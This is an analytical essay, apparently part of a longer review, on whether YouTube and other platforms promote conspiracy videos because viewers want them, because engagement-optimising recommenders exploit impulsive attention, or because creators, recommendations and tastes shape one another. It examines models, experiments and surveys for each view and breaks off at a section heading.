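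Tufekci argued that Google gains when people stay longer because it sells their attention to advertisers. Its algorithm, she suggested, seemed to have learned that people are drawn to material more extreme than what they started with. She compared YouTube to a restaurant that keeps serving sugary, fatty food because customers finish it, and whose managers tell the health department they are only serving what people want.

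Tufekci acknowledged that good data were hard to get, and Morris (2018), in *How YouTube Pushes Viewers Towards Extremism*, called her exercise unscientific. Her examples suggest that the system favours intensity. Ultramarathon videos are more intense than jogging videos, but they aren't false, and many joggers may be pleased to find them. To show that the system promotes videos people neither believe nor value, she would have needed to know what viewers thought of the videos.

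A recent test on Instagram gives more direct evidence about the mechanism. In *I Created a Completely Fresh Instagram Account*, Harrison Dupré (2026) describes searching for neutral terms such as "synagogue" and "rabbi". Some of the results were antisemitic. She tapped on a few of these and looked through the accounts that had posted them, without liking or following anything. Within 20 minutes, her home feed contained antisemitic conspiracy theories. She was investigating this material, not enjoying it, yet her attention seems to have led Instagram to recommend more of it. A test of one account on one day can't establish how common this is, and Instagram may have relied on her searches more than her taps.

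The *WIRED* feature also mentions an academic who interviewed people at a flat-Earth convention and found that almost all had discovered the subject through YouTube's recommendations. This fits the attention view's prediction that the videos reach people who never looked for them. But a convention draws people who were persuaded, so the interviews would miss the far larger number who may have clicked away. Some of the persuaded were also already interested in conspiracy theories. Mark Sargent, a prominent flat-Earth video maker, came across the idea on YouTube in 2014, but he had long been intrigued by conspiracy theories about UFOs and Bigfoot.

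### Facebook's finding and YouTube's denial

In November 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, published *A Blueprint for Content Governance and Enforcement*, a note that Facebook (2020) later sent to Dutch officials. He wrote that wherever the company drew the line between allowed and banned content, people engaged more on average with content close to that line, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". The pattern held for revealing photographs and for offensive posts that fell short of hate speech. Zuckerberg said the company was most concerned about clickbait and misinformation, and proposed to show people less of anything near the line.

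This is better evidence than the early tests, because Facebook could compare what large numbers of people did with what they later said. The admission was also awkward for the company. An internal presentation from the same year had warned that Facebook's algorithms "exploit the human brain's attraction to divisiveness", as The Wall Street Journal's *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (2020) revealed. But Zuckerberg gave no figures for the size of the effect, and his category included everything from swimwear to fake news. Engagement on Facebook also includes angry comments, and a post can attract many of these even if hardly anyone spends long on it. The finding may not apply to time spent watching conspiracy videos.

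In March 2019 Neal Mohan, then YouTube's product chief, told the *New York Times* that extreme content did not drive more engagement or watch time than other types. TheWrap, which reported the interview, noted that nobody had defined "extreme". Mohan added that promoting such videos would be bad business because many advertisers refuse to appear beside them.

In his 2021 post for YouTube, Goodrow wrote that flat-Earth videos get far fewer views on average than round-Earth ones. He also wrote that when YouTube demoted salacious and tabloid-style videos, watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months, compared with having no limits.

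Low average views are weak evidence, because views depend partly on how often YouTube recommends a video, and by 2021 it had been demoting flat-Earth videos for two years. An average can also hide a minority, as in the viewing panels. Suppose 5% of people watch a conspiracy video for 40 minutes and everyone else watches it for one minute, while everyone watches a cookery video for four minutes. The conspiracy video's average is just under three minutes, so Mohan's statement would be true of it. But a personalised system that can identify the 5% will offer them the conspiracy video.

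That answers Mohan, but it also makes the demand view more plausible, because the 5% might be people who love conspiracy theories. The attention view explains their recommendations only if many of them can't stop watching and later wish they had stopped.

The tabloid result is harder to reconcile with the attention view. If such videos held attention best, demoting them should have reduced watch time on YouTube. Perhaps they lengthened individual visits but made people less likely to come back. In that case, a platform that maximised watch time over months would benefit from demoting them, and the attention view would apply mainly to systems that optimise for the next click or the current session. However, tabloid videos differ from conspiracy videos, and Goodrow gave only the one figure.

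The argument about advertisers is weaker than it looks, because a conspiracy video that carries no advertising can still keep someone on the site for the next video, which does. YouTube's engineers were also working towards a target for viewing time, not revenue. In 2012 the company set out to reach a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016, ten times the 2012 level. Susan Wojcicki, who became chief executive in 2014, later said the goal had been "a religion at YouTube, to the exclusion of nearly all else". YouTube met the goal in October 2016.

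Lawyers questioned Goodrow about this target in February 2026, at a Los Angeles trial over social media addiction. According to Dawn, he replied that "YouTube is not designed to maximize time". Channels TV's *YouTube exec says goal was viewer value not addiction* (2026) reported him saying that the company would regard relentless scrolling as a failure. The next month a California jury found YouTube and Meta negligent for harming a teenager's mental health through addictive features, The New York Times (2026) reported, and YouTube said it would appeal. The verdict did not concern which videos the products promoted.

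### An impulsive self and a reflective self

A platform could go wrong in this way even if its only goal were its users' happiness. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) begins with a guest at a party who eats nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host may conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away.

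In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and the reflective self's preferences count as what the user really wants. Items such as videos arrive one after another. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user goes straight on to the next one. If it doesn't, the reflective self decides whether to stay. Four quantities determine what happens:

- *v̄* is the average value of an item to the reflective self, for as long as that self is still interested.
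- *W* is the value of whatever else the user could be doing in the same time.
- *q* is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the content's "span".
- *p* is the chance that an item appeals to the impulsive self. They call this "moreishness".

A visit therefore has a wanted part and an unwanted part. The wanted part lasts until the reflective self has had enough, which takes 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, and each item brings a net benefit of *v̄* − *W*. The unwanted part lasts as long as impulse keeps the user there. It averages *p*/(1 − *p*) items, and each one brings no benefit and costs *W*. Adding the parts gives the user's expected welfare *S* and the expected number of items watched *T*:

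$$\mathbb{E}[S]=\frac{\bar v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p}\qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}[T]=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The reflective self also decides whether to visit. If expected welfare is negative, the user stays away and both quantities are zero.

Moreishness lengthens the visit and lowers welfare by the same stroke. Here are some invented values, with *v̄* = 3 and *W* = 1 throughout:

| Feed | *q* | *p* | Items watched | Welfare |
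|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Holds interest for longer | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| More moreish | 0.80 | 0.83 | 10 | 5 |
| More moreish still | 0.80 | 0.90 | 14 | 1 |
| Too moreish | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

Two of these feeds double the original session to ten items, but one doubles the user's welfare and the other halves it. A platform that sees only session lengths can't tell which it has built. If it keeps making the feed more moreish, sessions keep getting longer until the user abruptly quits, which Kleinberg and colleagues compare to going "cold turkey".

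Engagement can also be misleading when the user never acts on impulse. Let *q* be 0.9 and *v̄* only 1.5, with *p* at zero. The user again watches ten items, but welfare is 5, because each item is worth less and it takes more of them to satisfy her. A ten-part series that keeps postponing its promised proof might work like this. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in their model, if the feed with the most engagement isn't the best one for the user, it either is more moreish than the best feed or has a longer span and a lower value.

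Some moreishness can be good for the user, since gripping videos are often better videos. Suppose value rises with moreishness, so that *v̄* = 3 + 0.8*p*, with *q* still at 0.8. Welfare then rises from 10 to a peak of 11 at *p* = 0.5, where the user watches six items. A platform that maximises engagement will raise *p* further, to about 0.93, where she watches nearly 19 items and gets no net benefit from them.

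In other conditions, maximising engagement does little harm. If every possible feed has moreishness of at most *a*, and an average value within *b* of some typical value *v*₀, the user loses at most

$$2b\,\mathbb{E}[T^{*}]+\frac{a(v_0+b)}{1-a}$$

where *T\** is the number of items she would watch on the feed that is best for her. With *a* and *b* both 0.1, *v*₀ = 3 and five items watched, the loss is at most about 1.3. A platform with only mild, similarly valuable videos could therefore rank by engagement fairly safely.

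Kleinberg and colleagues extend the model to sites like YouTube, where people choose from a list and thumbnails can tempt the impulsive self. If each of *d* thumbnails has probability *p* of tempting it, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*d*, or 64% for 20 thumbnails with a 5% chance each. A longer list also gives the reflective self better options, so the best length depends on the videos.

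Kleinberg and colleagues' model doesn't include truth or belief. It explains the promotion of conspiracy videos only if those videos are unusually hard to stop watching for people who, on reflection, don't want them. The researchers don't measure whether that is so, and other videos, such as compilations of kitchen accidents, might be even harder to stop watching.

The model is also partly consistent with the demand view. Its users know roughly what a visit will be worth and come only if they expect to gain, so a regular visitor is better off overall even if every session runs too long. Munger, in *Susan Wojcicki Wants You To Think That YouTube's Algorithm is All-Powerful*, objects that an algorithm could keep people on unwanted videos only if they were completely passive. This objection applies more to some popular versions of the attention view than to this model, in which the user can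 refuse to visit and regains control whenever an item fails to tempt her, though later than she would like.

### What happens when ratings count

The attention view also needs the platform to leave regret uncorrected. Suppose YouTube is choosing between a conspiracy video and a tutorial that people are equally likely to click. The numbers are invented:

| | Conspiracy video | Tutorial |
|---|---|---|
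| Clicks per showing | 10% | 10% |
| Minutes watched per click | 12 | 8 |
| Minutes watched per showing | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Share of that time rated four or five stars | 20% | 70% |
| Valued minutes per showing | 0.24 | 0.56 |

If the system ranks videos by valued watch time instead of watch time, the tutorial replaces the conspiracy video in first place. The conspiracy video would have to keep people watching for 28 minutes per click to match the tutorial's valued minutes.

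YouTube has used surveys of this kind for years, and its defenders can say that this fixed the problem. The correction can still be too weak to change which video ranks first, because most of the ratings are predictions, and a model with little data tends to predict ratings close to the average. Suppose it predicts high ratings for 40% of the time spent on the conspiracy video and 50% of the time spent on the tutorial. This correctly reflects which video people prefer, but the predicted valued minutes are 0.48 for the conspiracy video and 0.40 for the tutorial, so the conspiracy video ranks first again.

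Even perfect predictions would correct only for dissatisfaction. A believer who rates 70% of her time on the conspiracy video highly gives it 0.84 valued minutes per showing, well ahead of the tutorial, so a system that rewards satisfaction would still recommend the conspiracy video to her. YouTube separately demotes borderline content, partly to handle such cases. The negative weights that X gives to blocking and muting have a similar limit, since users can privately regret what they watched without blocking or muting anyone.

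The invented numbers also depend on the conspiracy video holding people for longer, which is the least certain part of the argument. A real gap of 12 minutes to 8 might exist only because conspiracy videos are longer than tutorials, or because of who watches them. If YouTube shows conspiracy videos mainly to enthusiasts, the average viewing time will be high even if everyone else would leave within a minute.

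### Results that would count against it

An experiment could remove both problems. Researchers would recruit people with no history of interest in conspiracies and randomly assign them either conspiracy videos or other videos on the same subjects, of equal length and with equally tempting titles. If participants left the conspiracy videos as early as the others, the attention view would lose its main premise. If they stayed longer but were still glad a week later that they had watched, they would have had a taste for such videos all along, as the demand view claims.

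Surveys could test for regret more cheaply. In the model, the gap between how much people watch and how much they wanted to watch is *p*/(1 − *p*) items, so asking about both gives an estimate of moreishness. Surveys could also ask people to rate whole sessions. If impulse outlasts interest (*p* > *q*) and the videos have only modest value (*v̄* < 2*W*), ratings should fall as sessions get longer. If people who had drifted into watching conspiracy videos rated their longest sessions highest, it would be hard to argue that the system was keeping them watching against their better judgement.

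YouTube could also test the attention view by inserting short breaks at random after conspiracy videos and after ordinary ones. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a suggested break has little effect on someone who still wants to watch, but lets someone who is watching on impulse leave. If the attention view is right, the breaks should cause more people to leave after conspiracy videos than after ordinary ones. If they didn't, impulse would be a poor explanation of why people watch conspiracy videos.

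## The view that creators, recommendations and tastes shape one another

The demand view assumes that viewers' tastes are fixed, and the attention view assumes that the stock of videos is. Both can change over months or years. Creators check how many views they get, and viewers can develop new interests. On the feedback view, these changes alter later recommendations, so viewers' demand and the system's reward for attention are parts of one process.

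The woman who was watching a plumbing tutorial might go through it like this:

1. YouTube recommends a film about a plot to poison the water supply, because people with similar histories have watched it.
2. She watches twelve minutes of it, perhaps only because it is strange.
3. The ranking model learns from those minutes. It recommends the film to more people like her, and more films like it to her.
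4. The film's maker sees the views rise and makes a sequel, and other creators copy the idea.
5. The recommender now has more such films to choose from and can find one to suit more viewers.
6. After several films she is curious about the subject. She searches for it and subscribes to a channel.
7. YouTube treats the search and the subscription as signs of interest, and the process continues from step 3.

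A researcher who looked at her account after step 2 would find someone who had never asked for conspiracy videos, which fits the attention view, but after step 7 would find a subscriber who searches for them, which fits the demand view. It also makes little sense to ask what share of the outcome each cause explains. If nobody watched the film, the model would stop recommending it, and if the system didn't reward watching, her twelve minutes would not have affected anyone else's recommendations.

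How much the loop matters depends on its strength. Suppose a chance change in the recommender gives conspiracy videos *V* extra views. Each view leads on average to *c* further views because creators respond, and to *t* further views because tastes change. Those views have the same effects in turn, so the eventual total is

$$V\left(1+(c+t)+(c+t)^2+\dots\right)=\frac{V}{1-(c+t)}$$

as long as *c* + *t* is below 1. If both are 0.1, then 1,000 extra views become 1,250. If both are 0.4, they become 5,000. With a sum of 1 or more, viewing would grow until the videos ran out of willing viewers. If both numbers are close to zero, the loop hardly matters and one of the simpler views will do.

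### How readers who prefer the truth can seem to prefer falsehood

Creators' responses can also distort the evidence about what audiences want. In *The distorting effects of producer strategies*, Stewart, Arechar and colleagues (2024) show this with a game between a news producer and its readers. The producer publishes one story at a time, true or false, and sees what share of readers, *e*, engaged with it. The next story is true with probability *α* + *γe* if the last one was true, and *β* + *θe* if it was false.

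Readers gain from engaging with true stories and lose from engaging with false ones, but they don't always pay attention. Sometimes they can tell whether a story is true, sometimes they rely on their memory of the source, and otherwise they engage out of habit. They shift towards behaviour that has benefited them more, though less attentive readers do so less reliably.

In the long run, the share of stories that are false is

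$$v_f=\frac{1-\alpha-\theta v_{fc}-\gamma v_{tc}}{1-\alpha+\beta}$$

where *v*<sub>fc</sub> is the share of all stories that are false and get engagement, and *v*<sub>tc</sub> is the share that are true and get engagement. This equation holds however readers behave. A producer that makes *γ* and *θ* negative therefore ensures that more engagement goes with more false stories.

Take a producer with *α* and *β* at 0.75 and *γ* and *θ* at −0.5. If readers ignore everything, 25% of its stories are false, and if they engage with everything, 75% are. Now suppose one reader never checks whether a story is true. In a keen spell she engages with 80% of stories of either kind, and in a bored spell with 20%. These are the results for 100 stories in each spell:

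| | False stories published | False stories she engages with | True stories published | True stories she engages with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keen spell | 65 | 52 | 35 | 28 |
| Bored spell | 35 | 7 | 65 | 13 |
| Total | 100 | 59 | 100 | 41 |

False stories get more engagement only because the producer publishes them when the reader is keen to engage. Her preference for the truth helps keep the cycle going. If a false story harms her as much as a true one benefits her, then engaging with more than half of this producer's stories leaves her worse off than reading none. She gradually engages less, the producer responds by publishing more true stories, and she engages more again.

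Stewart and colleagues simulated 100 million randomly chosen rules of this kind. Every rule that succeeded in spreading misinformation raised the share of false stories as engagement rose. When readers were highly attentive and preferred the truth, true stories got more engagement than false ones. The gap in favour of false stories also shrank when the producer could respond only to a large group rather than to individual readers, so a personalised recommender could strengthen the effect.

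These producers set out to spread falsehood, unlike many YouTube creators. But a producer that wants only engagement can produce the same result if it wrongly assumes that readers prefer false stories. It publishes more of them whenever engagement rises, false stories then get more engagement, and this seems to confirm the assumption. When engagement-seeking producers tried out rules without this assumption, true stories ended up getting more engagement. In this model, rewarding engagement favours falsehood only if some producers also want to spread it or believe that readers prefer it.

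### What the news data show

To test the model, Stewart and colleagues took the 25 most recent stories from each of 20 mainstream and 20 misinformation news sites. In November 2020 they had 1,000 Americans rate the headlines for accuracy, then compared the ratings with engagement on Facebook. Headlines that seemed more accurate got more engagement if they came from mainstream sites (average correlation 0.13) and less if they came from misinformation sites (average correlation −0.11).

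Headlines that seemed accurate should have done better on both kinds of site if all readers were attentive and wanted the truth, and worse on both if all were attentive and wanted falsehood. Supporters of the demand view can easily reply that the two kinds of site have different readers, and that each audience gets what it wants.

Stewart and colleagues therefore surveyed 511 Americans, 124 of whom regularly used at least one misinformation site, and 119 Twitter users who had shared links to such sites. All groups were much more willing to click on and share headlines they thought were accurate. The correlation between perceived accuracy and willingness to click was 0.66 for people who used misinformation sites and 0.59 for the other Americans surveyed, where 1 is a perfect match.

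The preference for accuracy also appeared when the researchers used fact-checkers' verdicts instead of the respondents' own, which matters because someone who believes in a hidden cabal may rate a headline about it as accurate. A more serious problem is that these are stated preferences, and people may care less about accuracy when scrolling than they say they do.

The Facebook correlations are also small, accounting for only 1% or 2% of the variation in engagement, and come from a single snapshot. Nobody observed a misinformation site publishing more false stories after its engagement rose. These sites' least plausible headlines might also have been their most surprising, and Stewart and colleagues accept that novelty may play a part. Their results are a good reason not to infer preferences from engagement, but weaker evidence that producers' responses explain the pattern. The results also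 concern news articles, so they might not apply to conspiracy videos.

### Whether creators respond to engagement

*How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?* (Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak, 2026) describes a Twitter experiment that tested more directly whether attention changes what people produce. In September 2021, Twitter picked about 1.6 million users at random and multiplied the ranking scores of their tweets by 16 for about two weeks. Another 3.2 million users served as a comparison group. Users could see their likes, retweets and replies, but not how often Twitter had shown their tweets.

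The boosted users received 724 engagements on average, compared with 269 in the comparison group. Over the next two weeks, they each wrote 0.66 more tweets, over a baseline of 38.3, and spent about 1% more time on Twitter.

These figures give a very rough estimate of *c*, counting engagements instead of views. Tweets in the comparison group drew around 6.5 engagements each, so 0.66 extra tweets would bring in about four more engagements. The boost had supplied 456 engagements, which puts *c* at about 0.01. But the method Mummalaneni and colleagues prefer, which estimates each user's response separately, gives a much larger average of 0.042 extra tweets per engagement. At 6.5 engagements per tweet, *c* would be nearly 0.3, although most people's tweets get far less attention than that.

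Responses also varied widely between users. One extra engagement led the average user to spend about 8 seconds longer on Twitter, but most users barely responded, while the most responsive 1% spent more than two minutes longer on average. If conspiracy creators are unusually responsive, the loop could be strong for them and weak for nearly everyone else.

The experiment didn't study conspiracy content. It counted tweets regardless of subject, so a user who switched from gardening to conspiracy theories but tweeted as often as before would have shown no response. Twitter also didn't pay for tweets at the time, whereas YouTube pays many creators, which gives them more reason to follow their viewing figures.

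The evidence conflicts on whether recognition changes what people make. Mummalaneni and colleagues cite an experiment on Reddit in which people who received an award then wrote posts similar to the ones that had won it. A later study of an image-sharing site found the opposite. In Chandio and Nithyanand's YouTube data, creators seemed to follow viewers only in their use of angry language.

Some conspiracy creators are also motivated by things other than views. According to Guernica, Joshua Swift asked strangers in Minneapolis for two proofs that the Earth is round and posted their hesitations on YouTube. He had only 3,700 subscribers, but the videos earned him an invitation to speak at the 2018 Flat Earth Conference in Denver, where he told the audience, "We are the teachers now." A creator like this may keep going even if a platform stops rewarding him, because he already gets recognition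 from a small community. He is also closer to the model's producer with an agenda than to someone who would switch to cooking videos for a larger audience.

### How people came to believe in a flat Earth

This view also holds that exposure creates demand. The best-known evidence again comes from flat-Earth conferences, where Asheley Landrum, a science communication researcher then at Texas Tech University, interviewed 30 believers. According to Engadget's *Researchers blame YouTube for the rise in Flat Earthers* (2019), all but one said they hadn't considered that the Earth might be flat until they watched YouTube videos promoting the idea. YouTube had recommended these videos to most of them after they watched others about the 11 September attacks or faked moon landings.

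Landrum said in KQED's *How Ridiculous Ideas Gain Traction. We're Looking at You, Flat Earth* that many interviewees had at first ignored the flat-Earth videos, but the repeated suggestions gradually made them more curious. One man had been looking into theories about the Illuminati and the Sandy Hook school shooting. He finally opened a flat-Earth video intending to discredit it, and by the end he believed it.

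Each view can explain part of this. The interviewees already liked conspiracy videos, so the recommender was matching an existing taste. *Flat-Smacked!* (Olshansky, Peaslee and Landrum, 2020), which draws on interviews from the 2017 conference, likewise traces the movement to biblical literalism and earlier conspiracy theories. But liking conspiracy videos in general doesn't mean wanting to learn that the Earth is flat, and if the interviewees remember correctly, they turned the subject down several times before they wanted it. Afterwards they cared enough to travel to a conference, and by then their viewing histories would have looked like strong evidence of demand.

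The new belief may also make other conspiracy videos more appealing. Landrum said that it "comes packaged with a distrust in institutions and authority", according to the BBC's *YouTube aids flat earth conspiracy theorists, research suggests*.

Interviews with former believers suggest that loneliness also matters. Matthias, Benn and Harkin (2025), in *‘I think youtube’s turning me into a flat earther’*, approached nine people who had left conspiracy communities and interviewed the four who agreed. One had been off work after several deaths in the family and had plenty of time to watch YouTube. Flat-Earth videos appeared in this person's feed for months before they came to believe the Earth was flat. Another said that watching such videos had become enjoyable and almost addictive. These people may have wanted company, or something to fill the day, more than conspiracy theories. The recommender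 could have met the same need with other videos.

### The viewers who weren't persuaded

Because these interviews reached only people who had believed, they can't show how often exposure creates belief. They estimate the chance that a believer came through YouTube, but the strength of the loop depends on the chance that a YouTube viewer becomes a believer. The two are related by Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{believes}\mid\text{saw})=\frac{P(\text{saw}\mid\text{believes})\,P(\text{believes})}{P(\text{saw})}$$

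Suppose that 29 in 30 believers had seen flat-Earth videos on YouTube before they believed, as in Landrum's sample, and that 2% of Americans are believers, the share who told a 2018 YouGov poll that they were certain the Earth is flat. If half of all Americans had seen the videos, just under 4% of those viewers would be believers. If only a tenth had, about 19% would be. Landrum would have heard the same stories at the conference in either case. Even the correct percentage would overstate YouTube's effect if some of these believers would have been convinced elsewhere.

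Believers may also misremember how their interest began, dating it to a memorable video and forgetting earlier doubts. They have a motive to remember setting out to debunk the idea, because that makes their conversion sound more reasonable.

An experiment can include people the videos didn't persuade. Landrum and Olshansky (2020), in *Third-Person Perceptions and Calls for Censorship of Flat Earth Videos on YouTube*, showed 397 regular YouTube users one of four 30-second clips from a well-known flat-Earth film. The clips' arguments were scientific in style, conspiratorial, religious or based on what people can see and feel. Participants rated how convincing they found the clip and how convincing other groups would find it. They expected nearly every group to find it more convincing than they did, and the gap was 25 points out of 100 when they were judging people who hadn't gone to college.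 Landrum and Olshansky conclude that the videos probably convince very few people, at least on first viewing, and that much of the alarm comes from overestimating their effect on others.

Another paper from the same project, *Differential susceptibility to misleading flat earth arguments on youtube*, by Landrum, Olshansky and Richards (2019), found that people with little tendency to believe in conspiracies didn't find the arguments compelling, regardless of how much science they knew. Among people with a stronger tendency, those who knew less science were more receptive. These results make it unlikely that a single recommendation turns an ordinary viewer into a believer.

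Olshansky described a wider effect in Krafsur (2019), *But I Saw it on YouTube!*, where he said that scientific-sounding videos were persuading even people who weren't conspiracy-minded. He was more cautious in KTTZ's *Examining Flat Earth Believers*, where he said that such arguments mostly lead people to start questioning what they have been told, not to believe in a flat Earth. The experiment doesn't rule that out, because it measured reactions to one short clip, while the believers described weeks or months of suggestions. The loop also doesn't require a viewer to believe anything, only to become a little more likely to click next time.

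The evidence suggests that *t* is close to zero for most people after one conspiracy video. It may be substantial for a minority who already suspect conspiracies and see many of these videos, but nobody has measured it in that group.

### Can a loop explain any result?

Critics can object that the feedback view is too flexible. If viewing of conspiracy videos rises, supporters of the view can say the loop is running, and if it doesn't, they can say the loop must be weak or slow. They can also attribute the result to tastes, creators or the ranking in turn.

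The objection holds against anyone who merely says that everything affects everything else. It fails if supporters of the view say in advance how a temporary change should play out. The experiment that would test the demand view, in which a platform recommends more conspiracy videos to a random group for a month and then goes back to normal, can separate all three views. In their simplest forms, they make these predictions:

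| | Demand view | Attention view | Feedback view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewing during the month | Hardly rises | Rises | Rises |
| Viewing afterwards | Unchanged | Falls back quickly | Stays higher for some time |
| Searches and subscriptions afterwards | Unchanged | Hardly change | Rise |

A lasting rise in viewing could still mean that the extra recommendations had uncovered an existing taste. But if they only helped viewers discover that taste sooner, the comparison group should gradually discover it too and start watching as much. If the comparison group never caught up, the extra recommendations probably created some of the demand.

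The feedback view also predicts that if a platform gave some conspiracy videos extra views at random, their creators would go on to make more videos on the same theme than similar creators whose videos got no extra views. The demand view also expects creators to follow their audiences, but here the extra audience would come from random assignment and not from a difference in taste. Twitter's experiment had nearly the right design for this test, but its analysts would have needed to record what people tweeted about as well as how often.

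Chance should also matter more on this view than on the others. Two groups of viewers with the same initial tastes and the same ranking formula could end up with very different amounts of conspiracy content because a popular film appeared early in one group. If tastes and the stock of videos were fixed, the difference should fade once the film is no longer new.

If platforms ran these tests and found that viewing returned to normal within days and creators carried on as before, *c* and *t* would be close to zero and the feedback view would add little. Demoting conspiracy videos is a similar test. If there is a feedback loop, people should keep watching fewer of these videos for months after a platform stops recommending them, because creators lose their incentive to make them and fewer viewers develop the interest. If other channels quickly replaced the demoted ones and kept their audience,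 demand would seem to depend much less on the recommender.

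## Does watching a conspiracy video show that the viewer wants it?

The demand view and the attention view first disagree about how to interpret a record of someone watching a video. In *Recommended Selves* (2026), the philosopher Étienne Brown describes someone who scrolls past one video and stops at the next for twelve seconds. The platform records the same twelve seconds whether he wants more videos like the second, thinks it a waste of time and prefers the first, or stopped scrolling only because his spouse was talking.

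Defenders of the demand view prefer the example of someone who watches a hoax film for forty minutes. A talkative spouse can't explain that much viewing, but the other explanations remain possible. Viewers also spend some time on a video just finding out that it is dull. *Mend the Measurement Gap* (2026), a paper on short-video recommendation, points to methods that try to separate this time from time that reflects interest. Revealed preference depends on assumptions about alternatives, information and stable tastes, so an obvious check is to ask viewers what they want.

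### What Twitter users said about their feeds

For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Smitha Milli, Micah Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023, after preregistering their hypotheses and analysis. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, and hid the screen while it worked. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated both sets, mixed in random order, and said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one.

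Comparing the two feeds accounts for whom people chose to follow, since someone who follows angry accounts will see anger in both. But people may also prefer some of an account's tweets to others. Someone might follow a cousin for both her family news and her political rants, and like the rants best. Ranking the rants first would then match what that person would choose with finer controls. The question about each tweet was meant to test for this.

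The table shows how the engagement-ranked tweets differed from the chronological ones, in standard deviations. A standard deviation here measures how much the ratings varied within the chronological feed. By a common rule of thumb, a difference of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is moderate.

| Rating | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 |
| Anger the author expressed, political tweets only | +0.75 |
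| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 |
| Reader's feelings towards political opponents | −0.17 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Users slightly preferred the engagement-based feed's tweets overall, as the demand view predicts, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological selection. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement-based feed, even though users said they wanted its political tweets less.

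For their alternative ranking, the researchers took the same twenty or so tweets and kept the ten each person said they most wanted. This ranking reduced hostility almost entirely by removing attacks on the reader's own side, but attacks on opponents remained about as common. Stated preferences aren't always high-minded, and someone who believes in a hidden cabal might well ask for more videos about it.

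The study didn't measure accuracy or conspiracy content, and an angry tweet can be true. Tweets also take seconds to read, and Twitter's ranking rewarded replies, which people often write because they are annoyed. Watching a long video takes more commitment, so viewers who dislike one should usually leave. The gap between watching and wanting could therefore be smaller on YouTube. It could also be larger, because the impulsive self in Kleinberg and colleagues' model has more opportunity to keep watching when one video leads straight to the next.

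The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. The comparison would also understate the total effect if earlier rankings had already led them to follow angrier accounts.

### Newer evidence from news and social media

*News Consumption in the Digital Age* (Capozza, Haaland and colleagues, 2026) reviews several newer studies that found similar gaps. In one, Epstein and colleagues identified the values expressed in the X feeds of 715 Americans. Posts from accounts that people followed reflected the values they said they held, but the values that the ranking amplified were negatively correlated with those stated values. As on Twitter three years earlier, people had chosen their accounts fairly well, and the ranking departed from those choices.

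Braghieri, Levy and Trachtman found that even the pages people chose to follow on Facebook were more ideologically extreme and less reliable than the pages they said they wanted. Users seldom revised their lists and misjudged which sources were reliable. When the researchers asked them to choose again, their news became less slanted and stayed that way. This weakens one of the better kinds of evidence for the demand view, because a subscription to a conspiracy channel may reflect what the viewer wanted years ago.

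In 2025, Chopra and colleagues tested a news app that let readers change how it presented each story. By far the most popular option removed opinions and left only the facts, and hardly anyone chose to make a story more negative. Yet in an earlier experiment with real headlines, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%. People seem to click on alarming news when an editor shows it to them, but seldom ask for it.

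For *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia interviewed 20 Americans aged 18 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from sources that the ratings company NewsGuard considers unreliable. The interviewees explained this gap by blaming the platforms for putting engagement ahead of quality. The study can't show how common the gap is, because the researchers excluded people without one. However, they turned away only four people for that reason, while 34 others qualified for an interview.

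All of this work concerns news, politics or general social media use. It gives good reason to doubt that engagement always reflects what people want, but the gap between the two could be wider, narrower or absent for conspiracy videos.

### YouTube's surveys on borderline content

YouTube has surveyed viewers about borderline content, a category related to conspiracy videos. Goodrow wrote in 2021 that, in these surveys, such content satisfied "only a very small portion of viewers". He added that most viewers don't want YouTube to recommend it and that many find it upsetting. He didn't say how many people answered, what the questions were or how small the portion was.

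Goodrow offered these findings partly in answer to the question of whether borderline content gets the most engagement. They measure satisfaction instead, and they don't show how much demand there is either. Here are two invented cases in which YouTube surveys 1,000 viewers about a flat-Earth film:

| | Niche demand | Attention without value |
|---|---|---|
| Viewers surveyed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Watched the film | 30 | 300 |
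| Found it satisfying | 30 | 30 |
| Satisfied, as a share of all viewers | 3% | 3% |
| Satisfied, as a share of those who watched | 100% | 10% |

In the first case, the recommender has reached only thirty people, all of whom like such films. In the second, it has also held the attention of 270 people who got little from the film. Goodrow's statement would be true in both cases. YouTube could show which case is real by publishing the ratings that people gave borderline videos they watched after a recommendation, with subscribers to the channels counted separately.

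Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets Report* tried to measure regret directly, using volunteers' reports of videos they regretted watching. Misinformation was among the most frequent categories, and YouTube had recommended 71% of the reported videos. But recommendations drive about the same share of all viewing time on YouTube, according to the report, so the figure might be much the same even if people regretted recommended videos no more than others.

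Mozilla's other comparison is more useful. The volunteers were 40% more likely to report a recommended video than one they had searched for. This fits the attention view, although people may be happier with videos they searched for, whatever the subject. The volunteers had also joined a campaign about YouTube's harms, and some may have reported videos they thought were bad for other people.

### Sharing without believing

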